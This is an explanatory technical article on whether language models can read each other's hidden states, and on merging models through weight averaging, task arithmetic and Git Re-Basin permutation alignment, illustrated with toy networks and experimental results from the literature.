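# Shared pretraining and whether AI models can read each other's internal states

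## What it takes for one model to read another's internal state

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When several such models work on a task together, they normally exchange written messages. Developers can also pass information more directly, by taking the numbers one model computed while producing its text and inserting them into another model's computation. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen methods of this kind under the name latent communication. Whether the numbers are useful in the second model depends on how the two models were developed, and apparently in particular on whether both descend from the same initial training run.

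### Hidden states, attention and the cache

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with a large set of fixed numbers, called weights or parameters, and outputs a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

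The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text and adjusts the weights step by step so that the network predicts each next token better. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, put the amount of text at billions or trillions of tokens. The pretrained network is called the base model. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further on far less data, sometimes only tens of thousands of examples, so that the model follows instructions or does one task well. Continued pretraining also changes the weights, through a long second round of training on new text. Any model produced by such further training, or by pruning (removing parts of the network), is a descendant of the base model. A base model and all its descendants, whoever made them, form a lineage.

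Inside a layer, a feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately, while an attention part carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query q with the keys of all tokens so far, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values in those shares:

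softmax(qKᵀ / √d) V

Here the rows of K and V are the keys and values, and d is the length of a key.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The model fills the cache for the whole prompt at once, in the prefill phase, and then adds an entry at every layer for each token it generates, in the decode phase. The cache can be large. *PrefillOnly* (2025) gives a size of about 12 gigabytes for a 100,000-token request to Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta. Serving software already reuses caches across requests that open with the same text, and compatibility isn't an issue because the same weights produce and use the entries.

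When models communicate by text, the sender reduces its hidden state to one token at a time, and the receiver builds its own hidden states from those tokens. Liu estimates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, whereas a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits. It is unclear how much of that a receiver could use, but the state can hold alternatives and degrees of confidence that are lost when a single token is chosen. In a latent message, the sender instead passes on hidden states or cache entries, and software inserts them at some layer of the receiver. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, distinguish two ways of inserting them. Substitution replaces the receiver's state with the sender's, while augmentation keeps the receiver's state and adds the sender's, for example by having the receiver attend over both caches together.

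"Reading" here means only that the receiver's remaining layers turn the inserted state into a useful output. Deng and colleagues call the function from a cache to a next-token prediction the receiver's readout map. The receiver's weights define this map, so different receivers apply different maps to the same cache. The cache also depends on the sender's weights, because its keys and values are the sender's hidden states multiplied by the sender's matrices. Ordinary training does not reward agreement between the two models.

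### Same architecture, same family, same run, same weights

People use "the same model" to describe quite different kinds of pairs. A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how long its vectors are and how its parts connect. In Xiao and Zhu's comparison of well-known models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Different companies pretrained them separately. A hidden state from one is the right size to insert into the other, but Liu warns that this guarantees little, since tensors of the same shape may still encode incompatible features.

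A family is a set of models released under one name. Its members may differ in architectural details. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, for example, includes a model with 24 layers and vectors of 896 numbers and another with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a raw state from the smaller model does not fit the larger one. Models of different sizes may also come from separate pretraining runs, in which case they belong to different lineages, however similar their training data.

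Two models share a pretraining run when they come from the same base model, as with a base model and its chat version, or two firms' fine-tunes of the same downloaded weights. Liu describes the internal spaces of such models as close but not identical. Only two copies of the same weights have identical spaces by construction, and even then the software must track details such as each cache entry's position in the text.

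Models from the same pretraining run share both a random starting point and a course of training. In *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects*, Marincat (2026) separates these two factors in a small-scale experiment. Each of his systems consists of four copies of one frozen language model that pass short vectors to each other through added, trainable parts. Some systems share the random starting weights of those parts but went through the training data in a different order, while others differ in both.

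### Two networks with the same function

Two models can behave identically without being able to read each other's internal states, as a small example shows. Let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A takes a number x and has two hidden units with incoming weights (1, −1), so its hidden state is (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)). Its outgoing weights are also (1, −1), so its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. Network B is A with the two units swapped along with their weights, so its hidden state is (ReLU(−x), ReLU(x)), but its output is still x.

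| Network | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Hidden state at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Averaging the weights of these two perfect networks gives a network that outputs zero for every input. Passing A's hidden state to B also fails. At x = 2, A's state is (2, 0), and B's outgoing weights turn it into (−1)·2 + 1·0 = −2. The output has the wrong sign for every input except zero. In this case, swapping the two entries before B receives them fixes the problem. But even ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units, so the right order is hard to find. Algorithms exist that search for the reordering and undo it.

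Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this symmetry of hidden units to work by Hecht-Nielsen from 1990 and collect many others. For example, multiplying the incoming weight of A's first unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the hidden state at x = 2 becomes (20, 0), which the original A would read as 20. Attention allows even more such changes. In its plain form, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and make the compensating change to the key matrix. The two changes cancel in the dot product of queries and keys, so the model makes exactly the same predictions with entirely different keys in its cache. Most current models rotate their keys according to position, which restricts the changes one can make. One can also transform the values if the next weight matrix is changed to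 compensate.

Networks with the same hidden states can also compute different functions. If we keep A's incoming weights and change its outgoing weights to (1, 1), the network computes the absolute value of x from exactly the hidden states that A uses to compute x. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call this a double dissociation, meaning that function and internal state can each change while the other stays the same.

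This is a reason to expect ancestry to matter. Separate pretraining runs normally begin from different random weights, so nothing makes a unit in one network respond to the same inputs as the unit in the same position in the other. A descendant starts from its base model's trained weights, with the same order of units, the same scales and the same coordinates for its keys, and departs from them only as far as further training moves the weights. The argument does not show how far the weights can move before the states stop being readable. It also does not rule out a simple map between the states of separately trained models.

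### Four tests of compatibility

The crudest test is to average the weights of two models and see whether the result still works, which requires the models to have weights of the same shape throughout. Researchers usually measure the loss barrier, which is how far the error rises above the average of the two endpoints along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A barrier close to zero is called linear mode connectivity. The toy network computes (1 − 2t)²x at a fraction t of the way from A to B, so its output falls to zero at the halfway point and returns to x at B.

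Researchers can also test whether two models' features correspond, without changing the weights. A feature is a pattern in the hidden states that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as the language of a sentence. Many similarity measures use only the inner products between a network's hidden states for different inputs. Reordering the units does not change these inner products, as Theiss and colleagues point out, so A and B match perfectly by such a measure even though B misreads A.

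The next test is whether the receiver can use the sender's states through a fitted map. Model stitching tests this by passing the output of one network's early layers through the map and into another network's later layers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes fitting the map to match the receiver's own state as closely as possible from fitting it to make the stitched network perform its task as well as possible. A working map may also exist in only one direction. For example, a map can turn a state that holds x into one that holds the absolute value of x, but no map can then recover the sign. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore requires a working map in each direction before two representations count as functionally similar.

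A very flexible map may also succeed by memorising its examples. To guard against this, Marincat compares four options of increasing flexibility: no map, a rotation (possibly with reflection), a general linear map, and a small neural network. He classifies each pair of systems by the least flexible option that works on values he did not use for fitting.

Direct reuse is the strictest demand on the states themselves: the receiver consumes them with no fitted map and no recomputation. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, tests it by transplanting a sender's state into a running receiver and scoring the result against two reference runs of that receiver, one on the clean input and one on a corrupted input:

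recovery = (p_transplant − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Each p is the probability the receiver assigns to the right answer. If p is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 with the transplant, recovery is 0.75.

Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another, except that a state that can be read directly can also be read through the identity map. A and B have corresponding features and a perfect map between them, yet fail at averaging and at direct reuse. Averaging can also succeed where direct reuse fails. For example, suppose network C has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weights (1, 1), while network D has incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (0, 1). Both compute ReLU(x), and so does every network on the straight line between them. But applying C's outgoing weights to D's hidden states gives twice the right value, and applying D's outgoing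 weights to C's hidden states gives zero. Direct reuse can in turn succeed where averaging fails. Reordering the units inside the feed-forward parts of a language model leaves the hidden states passed between layers unchanged, so the original model can read them directly, but averaging the two models' weights can ruin the network.

Matching features are weak evidence for a similar reason. *SharedSAE* (2026) notes that two models may tie the same feature to similar contexts and still use that information differently when they predict. Even nearly identical caches can produce different results. Deng and colleagues argue that because softmax weights each key relative to the others, a displacement too small to show up in the usual measures of closeness can change which key scores highest and shift attention to a different token.

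Whether shared pretraining is necessary, sufficient or only helpful may depend on the test. It is sufficient if any two models descended from the same base model pass, however much further training has changed them, so one failing pair would show that it isn't. It is necessary if no two models from separate pretraining runs ever pass, so one passing pair would rule that out. If it is neither, shared pretraining may still raise the chance of success or reduce the fitting required. Two models could also agree for reasons other than shared pretraining. Bagheri proposes that developers first publish an interface specification and then train unrelated models to meet it.

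## Averaging and adding the weights of models with one base

Someone who holds the weights of two models can average them number by number and run the result as a single model, without either model sending the other a message. The averaged model fails if the two models learned to use their units differently, as happened with networks A and B. Researchers have therefore used averaging to find out how much training two networks must share for their average to work. Most of the controlled experiments described here date from 2019 to 2023 and used image classifiers far smaller than today's language models, but current practice in merging language models is based on them.

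### How much shared training removes the barrier

Let E(W) be the share of test examples that a network with weights W gets wrong. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the barrier between two networks as

barrier(W₁, W₂) = max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where the maximum runs over all α from 0 to 1. If the two networks err on 8% and 10% of examples and the worst mixture on the line between them errs on 40%, the barrier is 31 points. In practice they tried 30 evenly spaced values of α and counted anything under 2 points as no barrier, to allow for noise. Definitions vary a little. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey, subtract the worse of the two ends instead of their average. For ends of 10% and 20% with nothing worse in between, the first definition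 gives 5 points and the second gives zero, so barrier heights from different papers are comparable only when the two ends perform about equally well.

In their branching experiment, Frankle and colleagues varied the amount of shared training and held almost everything else fixed. They trained a network from random weights for k steps and made two copies. They then trained each copy to the end on the same images, but in a different random order and with different random alterations. They measured the barrier between the two finished copies and repeated the experiment for many values of k. Each result averages nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

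At k = 0 the copies share their random starting weights but no training. For every network except the smallest, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing, so the copies could not be averaged. This is more surprising than the failure of networks A and B, because these copies began with the same units in the same order and at the same scales, and trained on the same data. Sharing a starting point evidently does not keep two networks aligned through a whole training run.

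As k grew, the barrier shrank and then vanished, at these points:

| Network | Training images | Branch point at which the barrier vanishes | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photographs) | epoch 28 | 16% |
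| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The figures are for errors on test images. On the training images, the ResNet-50 barrier vanished later, and the Inception-v3 barrier remained at every branch point tested.

Copies that branch late are easier to average because of the state the network has reached when they separate, not because they have less time left to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps whatever the branch point, with the learning rate (the size of the training steps) back on its original schedule. The results were indistinguishable from those of copies trained only for the remaining steps. The experiment doesn't show what the network acquires in those early steps. It also keeps both copies on the same task, whereas two developers who take the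 same base model usually want different things from it.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, came closer to that situation by changing the task after pretraining. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned two copies of it on a new kind of image, such as sketches or chest X-rays. For comparison, they trained pairs of networks on the same images from random weights. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks, and some weighted averages of the two did slightly better than either network. They found clear barriers between the networks trained from random weights, even when both had started from identical weights, which agrees with the result at k = 0.

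Neyshabur and colleagues also compared hidden states using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On chest X-rays, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 after the first of the network's four main stages, 0.41 after the third and 0.16 after the last. Two networks trained from random weights scored below 0.01 at the first three stages and 0.04 at the last. The fine-tuned pair was highly similar only relative to the other pair, and hardly so near the output, though Neyshabur and colleagues describe it as highly similar across layers. The pretrained network and the fine-tuned version of it were even less alike, scoring 0.05 at the last stage. Networks can evidently have no barrier between them even when their late hidden states differ a good deal.

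Neyshabur and colleagues then asked when in pretraining this common region forms. Researchers call such a region a basin, meaning a set of weights where error is low and stays low along the straight line between any two points. Networks fine-tuned from checkpoints saved well before the end of pretraining reached the same final accuracy as those fine-tuned from the final checkpoint. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that the model enters its final basin partway through pretraining. In their account, networks fine-tuned from it after that point stay in the basin.

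### Model soups

Developers commonly fine-tune a pretrained model many times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and delete the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the versions' weights instead. A uniform soup averages all of them. A greedy soup starts with the best version and tries the others in order of rank, adding each one only if the averaged model does no worse on held-out data as a result. Neither method requires further training.

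Their main test used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet, varying the learning rate, the length of training and the treatment of the images. The best single version classified 80.38% of test images correctly, and a greedy soup of five versions reached 81.03%. The uniform soup of all 72 scored 79.97%, below the best version but above every other one. On five test sets with unusual images, such as sketches, the best version averaged 47.83%, the greedy soup 50.75% and the uniform soup 51.45%.

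With ViT-G, a larger image model, the greedy recipe selected 14 of 58 versions and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the version that had done best on held-out data. For BERT and T5, two early language models from Google, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 32 versions for each of four text classification tasks. In these experiments, which they call preliminary, the greedy soups improved on the best version by between 0 and 0.8 points.

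The uniform soup is stronger evidence about ancestry than the greedy one. The greedy recipe leaves out any model that would make the average worse, so its success shows only that some descendants of a base model can be averaged. The uniform soup included all 72 descendants and was still a good model. Wortsman and colleagues did find barriers between some pairs, mainly when fine-tuning had used high learning rates.

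### Subtract, scale, add

All the models in a soup learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different ones. They subtract the base model's weights θ₀ from the weights θ_A of a version fine-tuned on task A, and call the difference a task vector:

τ_A = θ_A − θ₀

They then add one or more task vectors to the base model, multiplied by a scaling factor λ that they choose on held-out data:

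θ_new = θ₀ + λ(τ_A + τ_B + …)

A negative sign in front of a task vector should remove an ability instead of adding it. With four invented weights, the procedure looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model θ₀ | 0.50 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on task A | 0.70 | −1.00 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on task B | 0.50 | −0.60 | 2.10 | 0.30 |
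| τ_A | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| τ_B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both added, λ = 1 | 0.70 | −0.60 | 2.05 | 0.30 |
| Both added, λ = ½ | 0.60 | −0.80 | 2.025 | 0.30 |
| τ_A subtracted, λ = 1 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 2.05 | 0.30 |

The row for λ = ½ is the average of the two fine-tuned models. In general, a uniform soup of k models is the base model plus 1/k times the sum of their task vectors, so soups are a special case of task arithmetic. In this example, the two tasks mostly changed different weights, so their task vectors add with little interference. They conflict only at the third weight, which fine-tuning on task A decreased and fine-tuning on task B increased.

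Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks, including reading digits, recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images. They then added the task vectors in pairs. On average, the combined models kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. With all eight vectors added, the best model kept 91.2%. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) later repeated plain addition as a baseline on several versions of CLIP and T5 and obtained between about 77% and 91%, depending on the model.

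In the negation experiments, subtracting each of the eight task vectors from the largest CLIP model tested lowered average accuracy on the task to be forgotten from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which was supposed to stay the same, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left average accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9%. The forgetting therefore depended on the direction of the task vector, not just its length.

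They also tried negation on a language model, GPT-2 Large. Fine-tuning it on toxic internet comments produced a version whose output was toxic 57% of the time. Subtracting that version's task vector from the original model cut the original's toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9.

Task vectors also support analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without labelled Yelp reviews, Ilharco and colleagues took the vector for classifying Amazon reviews, added a vector from language modelling on Yelp text, and subtracted one from language modelling on Amazon text. For a mid-sized T5 model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0%, compared with 93.4% from fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews.

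Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and found 427 checkpoints compatible with their own fine-tuned T5 models. They added the task vectors of these checkpoints one at a time and kept the best for each of four tasks. The average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. That is a small gain for a choice among 427, but it shows that fine-tunes by people who never coordinated can be combined usefully. None of these experiments tested whether matching weight shapes would be enough, since the models in all of them shared one pretrained starting point, as Ilharco and colleagues point out.

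### Why small changes add up

A tiny network shows why the size of the changes matters. Suppose it computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) with both weights equal to 1, so the input x = 1 gives the output 1. Raising either weight by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Raising both gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, very close to the 1.2 that adding the two effects would give. If the changes are ten times larger, each alone raises the output by 1, but together they give 2 × 2 = 4 instead of 3. The effects of small changes nearly add, and the discrepancy grows with the product of the changes.

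The same holds for a large network. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs f with respect to the weights at θ₀, then for small task vectors

f(θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jτ_A + Jτ_B

In this nearly linear region, averaging the weights of two models gives about the same outputs as running both and averaging their outputs, a standard technique known as ensembling. Wortsman and colleagues compared soups with ensembles and found that their accuracies were similar at small and moderate learning rates, while at high learning rates, which move the weights further, the ensembles did better. They also derived an approximation for the difference in loss:

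loss(soup) − loss(ensemble) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) × (−c + β²v)

Here c is the curvature of the loss along the line between the two models, v measures how much the models disagree about the classes to which the soup gives high probability, and β calibrates the soup's confidence. The soup does better when the loss is valley-shaped along that line and the models disagree less. This estimate correlated strongly with the measured differences when the highest learning rate was left out.

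Song and Zheng give a simple guarantee for the midpoint of two models:

loss(average) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. They take this to explain why a shared base is so important, since descendants of one model end up close together. The measurements by Neyshabur and colleagues support this only in part. On clip art, the distance was about 178 between two fine-tuned networks and 822 between two trained from random weights, so the guarantee is some 21 times weaker for the second pair. But on chest X-rays the distances were 200 and 255, which weakens it by a factor of only about 1.6, and there too they found a barrier between the networks trained from random weights. Distance can't be the whole explanation, unless the loss also curves much more sharply around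 those networks.

Linearity is also not enough for adding different tasks. The effects of two task vectors add, but τ_B could still ruin the outputs on task A. The sum works only if each task vector has little effect on the model's outputs for the other task's inputs, a property called weight disentanglement. Ilharco and colleagues suspected something similar when they noticed that task vectors are usually at nearly right angles to each other (close to orthogonal), as τ_A and τ_B are in the table above. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition.

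*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) separates linearity from disentanglement and finds that disentanglement is what matters. CLIP shows very little interference between tasks within a small region around its pretrained weights, even though fine-tuned CLIP models aren't strictly in the linear regime. Replacing the fine-tuned networks with their linear approximations reduced interference further. The merged models then kept more of their single-task accuracy, but that accuracy was so much lower that they did worse overall. So treating the models as almost linear is a useful approximation, but real merged models depart from it and perform better as a result.

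It is still unclear why pretraining would produce disentanglement. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) says that the success of task arithmetic still lacks a fundamental explanation. It proposes that disentanglement and orthogonal weight vectors have a common cause, and adds a term to fine-tuning that pushes towards orthogonality. Adding this term improved several merging methods in the paper's experiments.

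### What averaging does to the hidden states

Low error at the midpoint is a fact about outputs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked at what happens inside the averaged network. Let h(θ) be the hidden state at some layer of a network with weights θ. They found that, for nearly every layer and all the mixtures they tested,

c · h(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αh(θ_A) + (1 − α)h(θ_B)

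for some positive number c. In other words, the hidden state of the averaged network points in the same direction as the average of the two original hidden states. They call this layerwise linear feature connectivity. It held for networks that had branched after a little shared training, and also for separately trained networks once an algorithm had reordered the units of one to match the other. It did not hold for separately trained networks left as they were. They also prove that the property implies the absence of a large barrier: if both networks err on at most a share ε of examples, no mixture errs on more than 2ε. All their tests used image classifiers.

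This ties mergeable weights to related hidden states, but not to identical ones. Zhou and colleagues compared the hidden states of the two original networks with each other and found that they clearly differed. A little algebra shows how averaging can succeed anyway. Let H_A and H_B be the hidden states that enter a layer in each network, and W_A and W_B the layer's weights. Before any ReLU, and supposing that the earlier layers have averaged well, the midpoint network computes

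½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ¼(W_AH_A + W_BH_B + W_AH_B + W_BH_A)

The last two terms are cross-readings, in which one network's weights act on the other's hidden state. The result equals the average of the two original outputs exactly when

W_AH_B + W_BH_A = W_AH_A + W_BH_B

Zhou and colleagues call this property commutativity. Together with a weak form of additivity for ReLU, it implies layerwise linear feature connectivity.

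The condition concerns only the sum of the two cross-readings. Networks C and D could be averaged, even though direct reuse failed in both directions, because their two errors cancel in that sum. A successful average still makes direct reuse more plausible than it would be for an unrelated pair, because one easy way to satisfy the condition is for both cross-readings to be roughly right.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) extends the finding to models fine-tuned on different tasks from one base. Adding two task vectors to the base model produces hidden states that are approximately the sum of those produced by adding each vector separately. The paper acknowledges that it does not explain why adding hidden states should produce a model that is good at both tasks.

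### Descendants that do not average

Shared pretraining does not always put fine-tuned models in one basin. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, 2022) studied many fine-tuned versions of one BERT model. Within each task, the versions differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small added classification layer. On three tasks (whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical), the versions fell into clusters. The line between two models in the same cluster had no barrier, but many pairs from different clusters had large barriers between them.

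The clusters corresponded to different ways of solving the task. In the first task, one can often guess correctly by checking whether the two sentences contain the same words. Juneja and colleagues tested the models on sentence pairs designed to make this shortcut fail, such as pairs that differ only in who did what to whom. Models in one cluster mostly used the shortcut anyway, while models in the other relied more on syntax. Cluster membership also predicted how models trained on the question task handled pairs that differed only in word order. Longer training did not bring the clusters together. Some models near the edge of a cluster moved to the larger one, but those near the centre became more firmly settled in their own.

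This shows that descent from one base model does not guarantee that two models can be averaged. It is less clear how widely the result applies. Each version started with its own random classification layer, so the models did not share quite all of their starting weights. In the CLIP soups, by contrast, the final layer started from an already useful classifier. Juneja and colleagues also did not test whether a model in one cluster could read the hidden states of a model in the other, and a barrier doesn't rule that out.

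Juneja and colleagues' finding is compatible with the BERT soups of Wortsman and colleagues, because the greedy recipe skips a model from the wrong basin. On the grammar task, where Juneja and colleagues found separate clusters, the BERT soup was no better than the best single version. This would be expected if few of the other versions could be averaged with the best one, but there are other possible explanations.

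Fine-tuned models can also merge poorly when their weights are far from the base, even if each model works well by itself. Ilharco and colleagues found that raising the fine-tuning learning rate degraded the merged model faster than it degraded the individual models. Wortsman and colleagues note that at the highest learning rate in their study, fine-tuned models lay far from the pretrained weights and the greedy recipe often excluded them.

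### Merging language models now

Since these experiments, merging has become a mainstream part of language-model development, according to a survey by Song and Zheng. They note that it has dedicated software, such as MergeKit, and report that merged models have reached the top of public leaderboards. Developers usually merge fine-tuned versions of a single open-weight model, for example one from the Llama, Mistral or Qwen families. Song and Zheng call shared pretrained initialisation the most important single factor in whether models can be merged. The literature they survey has mostly merged models with a common base, so it is better evidence that this works reliably than that merging models without one is impossible.

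Most newer methods still subtract, scale and add, but try to reduce conflicts between task vectors. Ruan, Yang and colleagues (2025) review many of them in *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* and note that plain averaging often falls short because it ignores such conflicts. One method, TIES-Merging, first resets the weights that changed least to the base model's values. For each remaining weight, it then checks whether the models' changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and merges only the changes in that direction. In the table of four weights, it would keep task B's increase of the third weight and discard task A's smaller decrease.

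Another method, DARE, deletes a random portion of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate. According to Ruan and colleagues, it can delete up to 90% of the changes without much effect on performance, but results get worse at around 99%. This fits the almost-linear picture, because if the effects of many small changes add, a random tenth of them, each multiplied by ten, should have about the same total effect as the whole set.

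Merging is harder after continued pretraining, which moves the weights further than ordinary fine-tuning does. The guarantee for the midpoint weakens with the square of the distance, so a pair of models three times as far apart may lose up to nine times as much. This is only an upper limit, and direct measurements of how merges worsen as continued pretraining proceeds seem scarce. The results on high learning rates also suggest that merges worsen as the weights move further, but they come from ordinary fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues describe WIDEN as a method that extends merging from fine-tuned to pretrained models. It splits each model's weights into magnitude and direction and measures how far each part has diverged from a common backbone. The existence of such a method suggests that the standard recipes work poorly on these models, but how much further training a lineage can undergo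 before averaging fails is still an open question.

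## Merging independently trained networks with Git Re-Basin

In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that barriers between separately trained networks exist mostly because two training runs can reach nearly the same solution but order its units differently, as with networks A and B. If they are right, the units in most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. These solutions would then all lie in a single basin or one of its enormous number of rearranged copies.

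Their evidence was indirect. Barriers between separately trained networks looked statistically like barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, object that the same similarity would appear if every pair of solutions had a barrier however their units were ordered. They therefore searched directly for reorderings that would remove the barriers. A ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 possible reorderings, too many to try them all.

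### Matching units

Permutation alignment leaves model A as it is and reorders the units of model B to match. The simplest version, activation matching, runs both models on the same inputs and records how strongly each unit responds. Suppose a layer has three units and we use three inputs:

| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
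| B1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The score for pairing two units is the sum of the products of their responses. For A1 and B1 it is 3·3 + 2·1 + 0·0 = 11.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| A2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| A3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

We want the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Taking the best single score first pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. Pairing A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3 gives 9 + 6 + 6 = 21, the best of the six possibilities. It also gives the smallest squared distance between the two sets of responses. This is a linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms solve it quickly even for thousands of units. If the matrix P_ℓ describes the chosen order at layer ℓ, the new weights of B are

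W′_ℓ = P_ℓ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ

so the rows follow this layer's new order and the columns follow the previous layer's. B still computes the same function.

Weight matching needs no data. It looks for the reordering that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. This is a harder problem, because a unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's units and its outgoing weights in the order of the next layer's, so the best pairing at one layer depends on the pairings on either side. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Their approximation starts with B's order unchanged and visits the hidden layers in random order. At each layer it holds the other pairings fixed and solves an ordinary assignment problem with the scores

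W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing ones. The algorithm repeats these passes until the pairings stop changing. On one graphics processor, the algorithm took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for a ResNet-50.

Both the repetition and the second term matter. Suppose two linear networks each compute roughly x and have the same first-layer weights, (1, 1.01), but A's output uses only the first unit and B's uses only the second. An algorithm that compares only incoming weights leaves the order unchanged, and the averaged network outputs about x/2. An algorithm that also compares outgoing weights swaps B's units, and the average outputs about x. On ImageNet, a merged ResNet-50 classified 51% of images correctly after repeated passes, but only about 7% when Ainsworth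 and colleagues stopped weight matching after one pass.

A third method trains the reordering to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results, but its advantage over weight matching was fairly small and it needed much more computation.

### How wide the networks have to be

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights and with different data orders. Reordering removed the barrier completely in some cases:

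| Network | Training images | Barrier after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | MNIST | zero |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-20, standard width | CIFAR-10 | clearly above zero |
| ResNet-20, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | zero |
| ResNet-50, standard width | ImageNet | 67% lower than without reordering |

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that the width had to be about four times the standard for VGG-16. These results show that averaging does not require shared training, provided the units can be reordered first. However, the evidence comes from small or unusually wide image classifiers, and both networks in a pair had usually learned the same task from the same images.

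Ainsworth and colleagues also merged two ResNet-20s trained on separate parts of CIFAR-100, where each network's data consisted mostly of classes that were rare in the other's. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but not a higher accuracy, and it did worse than an ensemble of the two.

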